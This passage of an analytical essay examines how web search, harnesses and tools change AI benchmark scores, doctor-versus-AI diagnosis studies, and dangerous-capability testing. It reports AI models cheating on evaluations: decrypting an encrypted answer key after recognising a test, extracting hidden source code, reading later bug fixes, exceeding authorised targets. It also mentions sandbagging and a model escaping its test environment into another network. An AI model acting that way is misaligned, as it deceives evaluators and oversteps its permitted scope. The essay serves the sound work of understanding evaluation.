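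The Provider Adapter avoids that penalty and matches the way customers use the products. It also passes Chollet's test, since its memory features are general rather than built for these games. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability also supports this score, because a lower score under other conditions doesn't negate reliable success under these. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It is hard to see how it could have done this without learning the games, because the Adapter contained no information about them.

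So the 99.9% is the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. The 62.7% measures whether it can still do so when it has to choose in advance what it will need to remember. That is useful to know, particularly for a developer whose software discards the model's reasoning after every step.

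## Web search and answers that were found rather than worked out

A calculator gives no answer until someone enters an expression, but a search engine may return a page where someone has already answered the question, which leaves the model little to do.

How much work a search leaves for the model depends on the page it finds. One example is the AIME problem about sums of three cubes, which contestants solve by considering remainders. A model with a search engine but no code interpreter might find any of the following.

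| What the search returns | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| An encyclopedia article on remainders | See that remainders help, split the problem into cases and count each one |
| A worked solution to the same problem with smaller numbers | Recognise that the method carries over and redo the counting |
| The contest's answer key | Copy the number |

The final answer could be the same in every row. Using the encyclopedia article is like using a reference book in an open-book exam, since the article helps with thousands of questions and was not written with this one in mind. With the answer key, the model is like Block's chess player Jones, who copied the grandmasters' moves. The worked solution is harder to judge. Mathematicians often look for solved problems like their own, and seeing that an old method fits a new case can take real understanding. But if only the numbers differ,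 adapting the solution is close to clerical work.

### Scores with and without search

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its makers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. The first scores, in early 2025, were therefore low, at 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1. The makers also wanted questions that a quick web search could not answer, according to *All evaluations*, a list of benchmarks from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

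R&D World (2026) collected these scores from the developers' own documents in June.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

Both companies have released newer models since then. In this group, the models that scored higher without tools gained less from them, partly because they had fewer questions left to get right. In each case, tools closed between 13% and 18% of the gap between the score without tools and a perfect score.

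Some of the 7.9-point gain could come from running code or from better memory rather than from search. The *Humanity's Last Exam* page in an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview lists the tools as web search, page fetching, code execution and compaction. The official leaderboard avoids this problem by leaving tools out, which is one reason Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists.

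SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, comes closer to testing lookup alone. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search products from Perplexity with search on and off. One of them, Sonar Deep Research, got more than twice as many SimpleQA questions right with search on, and about three times as many on Humanity's Last Exam. Search made almost no difference to any of the three products on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

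A right answer on SimpleQA without search shows that the model has stored the fact, while a right answer with search shows that the system can find it. A user who sees only the score with search could overrate the model's knowledge, much as Ward's participants overrated their own after using Google.

### Test answers on the open web

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI mainly wanted to know whether the products were finding the actual tests online. Researchers share test questions and answers on the site Hugging Face. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam restrict access to their files there, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some of these users had removed the marker text that helps developers keep test questions out of training data.

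The researchers logged every page that the three products retrieved and flagged Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. They found such pages for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% on SimpleQA, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, then found a different one in a leaked copy of the test and gave that instead.

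When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Repeating the same questions was important because leaked questions might be easier or harder than the rest. On GPQA, blocking the site lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the leaked questions, so it had been benefiting from the leaks, even though the products did no better on leaked questions than on others.

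The effect on the total score was small. Sonar Pro, another of the products, found leaked copies of 84 of the 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam. If blocking them lowered its accuracy on those questions by 15 percentage points, it lost about 13 correct answers, or half a percentage point overall. That could change the order of two closely matched models, but it explains very little of the gain when a score triples with search.

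Answers can also leak from sites other than Hugging Face. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam were lower than with ordinary search but still well above those without it. Some of the later pages probably repeated test answers, while others may have been useful new sources, and the experiment can't separate the two. The rates may not apply to other companies' products, since search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's previews.

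Outsiders can check for leaks only if they can see what a system read. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) looks for leaks in six sets of medical questions, mainly using Tongyi Deep Research because its searches, the pages it reads and its reasoning are all visible. For two of the sets, the researchers left out the shorter half of the questions, which were more likely to need only a remembered fact.

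### Claude and the encrypted answer key

BrowseComp tests whether a system can track down facts that are hard to find on the web. Its answer key is encrypted, so an ordinary search should not reveal it. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test, identified which one and decrypted the key.

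BrowseComp's questions are meant to represent questions to which nobody has prepared an answer. Decrypting the answer key took considerable skill, and one could argue that an encrypted key is just another fact that is hard to find, but decrypting it is little evidence of how the system would do on questions that have no key.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records how the company changed the scores after improving its checks for cheating. In a version of the test where several copies of the model worked together, the checks found 11 questions that the system had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The system got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best result with a single copy, Anthropic found three more such answers and marked them wrong without rerunning the questions.

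Losing three answers lowered the score by 0.24 points, so marking all 11 wrong would have reduced the first score to about 85.9%. It would also have treated the system as unable to answer eight questions that it could answer honestly. A system's use of a source doesn't show that it needed the source. Digital Andy, for example, sometimes retrieved information that its model could have supplied without retrieval.

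### How testers count forbidden successes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has searched its own test records for similar behaviour. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman), its report on the search, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. The report uses "solution contamination" for finding an answer that the system shouldn't have had, and "grader gaming" for satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task.

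To judge contamination, CAISI asks whether the information would have been available in the real situation that the test imitates. In one of its tests, models have to fix old bugs from public software. OpenAI's o3 twice downloaded a later version of the software and read the fix. Programmers often read other people's code, but the first person to fix the bug had no existing fix to read. Whether a web page is a fair source therefore depends on the task.

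CAISI had AI reviewers read the records of the runs and flag an "unintended solution" when cheating led directly to success. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of runs succeeded because the model found a published solution online. Models tried to cheat much more often than cheating worked.

The UK AI Security Institute puts more weight on the rules. Under its definition, as quoted by CyberScoop, a model cheats when it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, which can include searching the internet for solutions. A system that happens to find an answer key during a permitted search has arguably broken no rule. Its success would still be useless as a measurement, so CAISI's question about available information is also needed.

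A result can also depend mostly on successes achieved by forbidden means. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

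| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a run as a failure correctly records that the model didn't do the task as set, but it may understate what the model could have done. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Anthropic's method of removing the leak and rerunning the task avoids both problems, but it is expensive for tasks that take many hours, and the model may find another shortcut.

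Newer models may cheat less. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If Astra behaved the same way on METR's tasks, the choice of counting rule would hardly matter.

### Can search hide a poor memory?

Even when a model uses web search honestly, the result can give a misleading picture of the model. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed.

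GPT-5, which was new at the time, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. It got four out of ten for retrieving stored knowledge, which includes not making things up.

Hendrycks and colleagues test these abilities separately because a system might solve a more general task through "compensatory strategies". Looking things up can be one of these. If a user asks about a report that the system read last week, the system can reopen it and answer as if from memory. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds (2025) describes models that use very long inputs or external retrieval "to fake persistence".

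Search can also hide poor recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, on a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 72.6% of the questions it failed to get right, when it could have declined to answer. With a search engine, it might have answered many of them correctly, but it would still tend to guess when a search found nothing.

Supporters of the extended mind could answer that a reliable store of notes is a memory, as Otto's notebook was. To meet one item on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities, the system must use that store to apply a user's preferences and corrections consistently over time, without prompting. Suppose a user once mentioned a nut allergy and now asks for a cake recipe. A system that consults its notes only when the user refers to an earlier conversation would miss the allergy and might suggest almonds. If it checked them before every reply, it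 would behave much more like a person who remembers.

It is less clear whether the second system should get the points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, treats it as an open question whether memory, tools and prompts are comparable between people and machines in such tests. Reynolds instead objects to the equal weights. A system that can't retain anything new loses only ten points out of 100, which seems too few if memory is essential to general intelligence.

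### Knowing where to look

People have also long received credit for finding things out. According to his biographer James Boswell, Samuel Johnson said there are two kinds of knowledge, knowing a subject and knowing where to find information about it. People don't think less of a lawyer for looking up a case, and a good librarian may be able to answer questions on subjects she has never studied.

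This view is compatible with Hendrycks and colleagues' worry, because Johnson also distinguished two kinds of knowledge. A system can be excellent at finding facts and poor at retaining them, so it would be a mistake to treat its score for finding facts as evidence that it retains them. Han and colleagues similarly regard search as an essential ability in its own right. Because ordinary knowledge tests don't measure how well a system searches, they recommend dedicated tests such as BrowseComp.

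Memory can make a system look better at searching than it is. According to Section 6 of the summary of Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with its tools and 24.0% with no tools and no written reasoning. It could therefore answer almost a quarter of the questions from memory or by guessing. When a system like this searches, it may only be confirming an answer it could already give.

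*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduced a version of the test that removes this advantage by using only facts from the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than they had on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem harder, since people took about as long on them and solved a similar number. Much of the models' apparent skill at searching therefore depended on what they remembered.

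A search deserves most credit when it starts from general sources, rather than ones written to answer the test, and the model has to select and combine what it reads. Answering a SimpleQA question from the first line of an encyclopedia article shows that a system can find a fact, while comparing three conflicting accounts and working out which is right also shows judgement.

Finally, the test has to permit searching. A model that read the encyclopedia article on remainders and then solved the AIME problem would have done most of the mathematics itself. But its answer couldn't be compared with those of the teenagers who sat the contest, because they had to work without reference books.

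## The diagnosis study and the tools given to doctors

Doctors look things up as part of their job, so anyone comparing an AI system with a doctor has to decide what the doctor may consult. In June 2025, Microsoft announced a system that had diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as a group of physicians who worked without reference materials. A later version of the study, published in Science in October 2026, let physicians use textbooks and the internet. They did better, but the system was still right more than twice as often.

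### A panel of doctors played by one model

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* introduced the system, called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), to the public. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which picks its cases for difficulty and teaching value.

The study turned each case into a simulation. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with a summary of two or three sentences and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and gives only the information that each question or test would produce. If the file doesn't include a test, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong choice. Another model,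 the Judge, grades the diagnosis, and a program adds up the price of the tests and visits.

The Judge was OpenAI's o3, which also made the diagnoses in the main results. To check for bias, physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 human ones. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it had graded four of those too strictly.

MAI-DxO is a harness that directs one language model to play five doctors, who debate in text before each step. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, and another chooses the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to tests that are poor value, and the fifth checks the work for mistakes. One version of MAI-DxO also tracks spending. Another runs several panels separately and has another panel choose the best answer.

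One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the harness, o3 fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. With the harness, the panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a test supported this, and the cost was $795.

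| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Right | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

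Most of the system's lead over the physicians came from the model. o3 alone was almost 59 points ahead of them, and the harness, MAI-DxO, added between 1.3 and 6.9 points. The 3.3-point gain with no budget limit was not statistically significant, but the cost saving was. MAI-DxO helped weaker models more, and raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies.

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the AI scores for all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases than on the full set, so this mismatch doesn't explain the system's lead. Most of the recent cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

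### What the physicians had to do without

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians used the same text interface as the AI systems and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. The best physician diagnosed 41% of cases correctly.

The researchers told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. One reason was that the cases are published online. A typical summary describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A physician who searched for those details might find the case and its diagnosis, much as Perplexity's products found leaked copies of test questions. Search engines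 also show AI-written summaries, and Nori and colleagues wanted to measure what the physicians could do themselves.

Critics thought this made the comparison unrealistic. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had no access to textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues or feedback, which they called the core resources of modern medical practice. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* added that the physicians could not refer patients to specialists. Each physician therefore worked alone but was compared with a harness that simulated a consultation among five doctors.

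Carvalho and colleagues also argued that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The sample is small, but the physicians together made 764 diagnoses, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. A more important limitation is that generalists would normally refer many of these patients to other doctors. Nori and colleagues accept this, and say it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of cases. They ask whether an AI system should be compared with a single physician or with a hospital's whole team. They explain the result by saying that leading models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, which is a good reason to compare the models with the whole team.

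### The version in Science

In the 2026 version, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026) reports that general physicians got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases based on American emergency admissions, which are closer to ordinary practice, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

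The 36% is better compared with the 2026 study's own figure of 22% than with the 19.9% from 2025. That comparison suggests a gain of 14 points, but the references may not account for all of it. Neither Park nor Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, says how many physicians took part, whether the same ones worked under both conditions, or whether both groups saw the same cases. If the physicians with references were more experienced or had easier cases, the references added less than 14 points. Some physicians may also have found the published cases online, unless the researchers blocked access to them.

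The choice of cases mattered too. The system outscored physicians with references by 47 points on the journal's cases, and it outscored physicians by 33 points on the emergency cases. Because the cases differed, the physicians' higher score on the emergency cases is not evidence about the effect of references.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives scores for several models with and without the harness.

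| Model and cases | Model alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | Almost 87% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | About 85% | About 85% |

GPT-5 alone was more than twice as accurate as the physicians with references. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy, so the simulated panel seems to contribute almost nothing to the system's lead there. MAI-DxO did lower GPT-5's costs on the journal cases, from about $8,400 a case to about $5,400. Syzov describes this as the cost of running the AI, but the 2025 study used "cost" to mean the price of tests and visits, and put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case.

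On its own, GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5, but with MAI-DxO it did better, so which model looks better at diagnosis depends on the harness. Nori and colleagues had suggested that models given a simple prompt may fall back on general habits from their later training, and that the harness can override those habits. That might explain GPT-5.5's large gain, but we can't confirm it from the scores alone.

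### Three ways to make the comparison fair

Testing doctors and models unaided shows what each can do with what they have already learned. The 2025 scores for o3 alone and for physicians without references come closest to such a test. But banning references puts doctors at a disadvantage, because a model's parameters already contain much of the information in those references, whereas doctors can normally look up a disease they rarely see. ARC Prize could reduce this kind of advantage by leaving words and familiar symbols out of its puzzles, but a diagnosis test has to draw on medical knowledge.

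If both sides get the same tools, the comparison shows which side makes better use of them, but the tools may still suit one side better. A model can read far more than a person in 11.8 minutes, so the same medical library would help it more. It is also unclear what the human equivalent of MAI-DxO's panel would be. A physician could use the five roles as a checklist or discuss the case with four colleagues, and these might produce very different scores.

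Giving the AI and the doctors the same information is easier. *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* compared how well ten models and five specialists diagnosed vestibular disorders, which affect balance, from the same histories of 227 patients. The best two models each got 69.6% right, compared with 63.9% for the specialists' majority vote, a difference of about 13 patients that was not statistically significant. The gap is far smaller than in Microsoft's study, perhaps because these doctors were specialists, because they voted as a group or because the cases were less unusual. We therefore can't infer from this result how specialists would do on the journal's cases.

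A hospital deciding whether to use the system needs a different comparison, in which each side has its usual tools. The 2026 study came closer to this by allowing references, but the physicians still worked alone, and no specialists or teams took part. Doctors' usual resources also vary. A doctor in a remote clinic may have nobody to consult, while one in a teaching hospital can call a specialist, so the same AI system could be a large improvement in one place and none in the other. Some doctors now routinely use a language model, which makes it harder to treat the two sides as separate.

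Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that should come closer. According to Syzov, patients will receive standard care, including specialist consultations, and those who agree will also interact with MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The patients will also include people with minor complaints. The journal's cases included nobody who was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that the patient doesn't have.

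### Doctors who use the AI

Neither these comparisons nor the scores of 36% and 83% show how well a doctor would do with the AI's help. A doctor who always accepted MAI-DxO's diagnosis would score 83%. One who sometimes overruled it could score lower, or higher if she mostly caught its mistakes.

Trials that give AI to physicians have had mixed results, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reports a randomised study of an AI diagnostic assistant. In an earlier randomised trial with written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial found a modest improvement on patient-care tasks.

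The size of the benefit also depends on what the physicians would otherwise have used. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then reconsidered them the same day with a model's suggestions. They could not consult outside references until they had finished. This design rules out help from other sources, but a textbook or a second look at the cases might have produced some of the same improvement. The GPT-4 trial set a higher standard because its comparison group had conventional resources. Safety testers must also decide what the comparison group can use when they run uplift trials, which measure how much an AI system adds to what people could already do.

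## Testing for dangerous capabilities

The developer of a language model can't control what a criminal will connect to it, whereas a hospital can choose which version of an AI system its doctors use. Safety testers therefore want to know what someone could do with the model and any tools they could get, and what the model could do if it acted without anyone's approval. When a company's network is broken into, its losses don't depend on whether the model or its tools contributed more to the attack, or on whether the model understood what it was doing, which was Searle's concern. So testers usually give the model tools and count everything the system achieves.

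### The highest score a realistic user could reach

Suppose testers are worried about a small criminal group. Let *T* be all the sets of tools, including harnesses, that the group could realistically obtain, with "no tools" as one of the options. Let *s*(*M*, *t*) be the success rate of model *M* with tool set *t*. The testers choose a threshold θ in advance and treat the model as dangerous if

max<sub>*t* ∈ *T*</sub> *s*(*M*, *t*) ≥ θ

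In an invented example, the task is to take over a simulated company network, and the threshold is 20%.

| What the model has | Success rate | Could the group obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | Yes |
| A command line | 11% | Yes |
| A command line, free security programs and a public harness | 34% | Yes |
| A harness that a government agency spent years building | 60% | No |

The model would pass as safe on its no-tools score of 2%, but it fails because the highest score within the group's reach is 34%. If the testers were worried about a foreign intelligence service instead, they would also include the last row. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who might use the model.

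When the concern is a model acting alone, *T* also has to include tools the model could obtain for itself. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from the American consulting firm Booz Allen, describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. Testers who counted only the tools they had supplied would have underestimated what it could do.

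Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In the example, five attempts with only a command line would have a 44% chance of at least one success, well above the threshold. Whether to count retries depends on the target, since a real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), OpenAI counts a simulated network attack as solved if any of 16 attempts works, while the UK's AI Security Institute reports how far a model gets in an average attempt.

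Taking the highest score across harnesses can overstate a model's capability by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 15% with each of ten harnesses, and testers make 20 attempts with each. There is about an 85% chance that at least one harness will score 25% or more by luck, which would put a safe model over the threshold. Testers can correct this by running the best harness again with fresh attempts.

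The opposite error is harder to correct. Nobody can try every set of tools, so the highest measured score may be well below the highest possible one. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap. AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to divide up a task
- access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
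- generating several answers and choosing the best
- a harness that makes the model revise its work in stages
- several copies of the model that criticise one another

The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times more computing power. Testers who used only a simple prompt could therefore mistake a new model for a much weaker one.

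### When a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the cost of missing the danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Taking precautions costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average in false alarms, and doing nothing costs *pL* in missed dangers. Precautions are worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If missing a danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, testers should act when the probability of danger is above 1%. For a teacher choosing a mathematics tutor, overrating the model is usually the worse mistake. Given the same two scores, the safety tester could therefore have good reason to rely on the higher one, and the teacher on the lower one.

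In August 2026, OpenAI applied this kind of caution to Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened its controls on network access and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cyber test.

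False alarms also do harm. A company that withholds a model from criminals also withholds it from people who would use it to repair software. If testers raised the alarm about every new model, people would also have less reason to listen when one was unusually dangerous.

### What the rules and guidance require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of the most advanced models must use at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation, for example by adapting the harness, tools, prompts and computing time, or by training the model further. They have to meet two minimum standards:

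- Their elicitation must match what relevant "misuse actors" could do.
- It must match the model's expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

The first standard resembles the rule about the highest score, while the second covers dangers from ordinary use. The Code also requires testers to reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and does badly on purpose. Testers must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score. For most serious risks, the Code suggests at least 20 working days of testing.

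OpenAI sets out its rules in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in April 2025. OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A low score therefore shows only that the testers did not find a way to get a higher one. In May 2026, the company published a separate document on European and Californian requirements, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August, it was preparing another version of the framework.

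Anthropic and Google DeepMind have followed a similar approach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required testers to allow for the harnesses, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind aimed to test models with harnesses and other additions so that the results would apply to systems people were likely to build. Both companies have since revised these documents. The European Code requires developers to consider both realistic attackers, as Anthropic's policy did, and the systems people are likely to build, as Google DeepMind's framework did.

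METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines separate real failures from spurious ones that a little more work would fix, such as a model misunderstanding the format for calling a tool. An attacker could fix the format too, so a spurious failure is no evidence of safety. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European Code, but METR says the draft does not represent its own recommendations.

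The AI Security Institute has the broadest aim, to find "the full range of what models can be used to achieve". It notes that malicious users differ in their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. The European Code, in its rules on protecting models from theft, describes one type of attacker more precisely, as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Testers who described misuse in the same detail would find it much easier to decide which tools to include in *T*.

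Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published test reports with the Code's requirements. It records practices such as relaxing limits on how much text a model may write in cyber tests and reporting whether any of five attempts succeeded. If a standard is based on the state of the art, a test that meets it can fall short three months later because someone has released a better harness.

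### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a company's legal duties depend on whether it provides a model, a system, or both. Recital 97 describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. By this definition, ChatGPT would be a system even if it had no calculator or search engine. The rules for models still apply once a model is part of a system, so a company that sells a product built on its own model has both sets of duties.

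The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that AI agents will usually count as systems because they have some form of interface. It adds that a model's use of tools can still determine whether officials classify the model itself as posing a "systemic risk", the category with the strictest rules for models.

The Code of Practice goes further and treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. For example, a developer has to consider the risks from a model with a code interpreter and from the same model without one. The Code still distinguishes the model's skill from its circumstances. It lists the ability to use tools as a capability, but access to tools among the "affordances", the opportunities that a model's configuration and surroundings give it. This is close to Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities.

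Sun and colleagues warn that unclear definitions cause trouble when the law gives model providers and system providers different duties. Suppose a small company buys access to a large developer's model and adds a harness that searches software for security flaws. The small company provides the system, but the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice also expects the large developer to have considered the software that it could reasonably foresee others building around its model. If somebody later invents a harness that nobody foresaw, tests before release could not have included it. The developer would have to discover the danger by monitoring how people use the model, which the Code also requires.

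### What the new model adds

The highest score shows whether a system is dangerous, but it can mislead people about which part makes it dangerous. In the example above, suppose the testers also put an older model, which anyone can download, into the same public harness, and it succeeds 32% of the time. The new model still fails the safety test at 34%, yet releasing it would raise the criminal group's chances by only two percentage points. What the new model adds is

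max<sub>*t* ∈ *T*</sub> *s*(*M*<sub>new</sub>, *t*) − max<sub>*t* ∈ *T*</sub> *s*(*M*<sub>old</sub>, *t*)

The comparison works like an ablation that replaces the model with a weaker one. If the difference is small, withholding the new model achieves little, and the money would be better spent defending networks against the system criminals can already build. If the old model had scored 3%, the new one would account for nearly all the danger.

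Small differences can add up, though. If each of ten new models gives attackers two points more than the one before, they end up 20 points better off, although no single release looked important. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risks depends on how much a model helps a novice "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Under that wording, help from older language models does not reduce the measured danger of a new one.

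### People with the AI and people with the internet

In an uplift trial, the system being tested includes people. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with an AI model and the internet, and others with the internet only. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Researchers use safer tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Their tasks together resembled part of a more advanced procedure.

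| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

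This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because only about four or five people in each group completed the sequence. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial this size would probably have missed it. Such trials also take months to run and publish, so the models they tested are out of date by the time the results appear.

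Uplift trials can give very different results from tests of a model alone. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work very well and still be little help to someone who can't describe what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. The earlier trial in which doctors gained little from GPT-4 shows the same problem. But a trial with novices can't show how much experts would gain. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) reported that the newest cybersecurity models worked best alongside experienced security researchers. A test without human experts may therefore underestimate what a skilled group could do.

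### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. The company described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics replied that other models, or other companies' systems, could do much the same.

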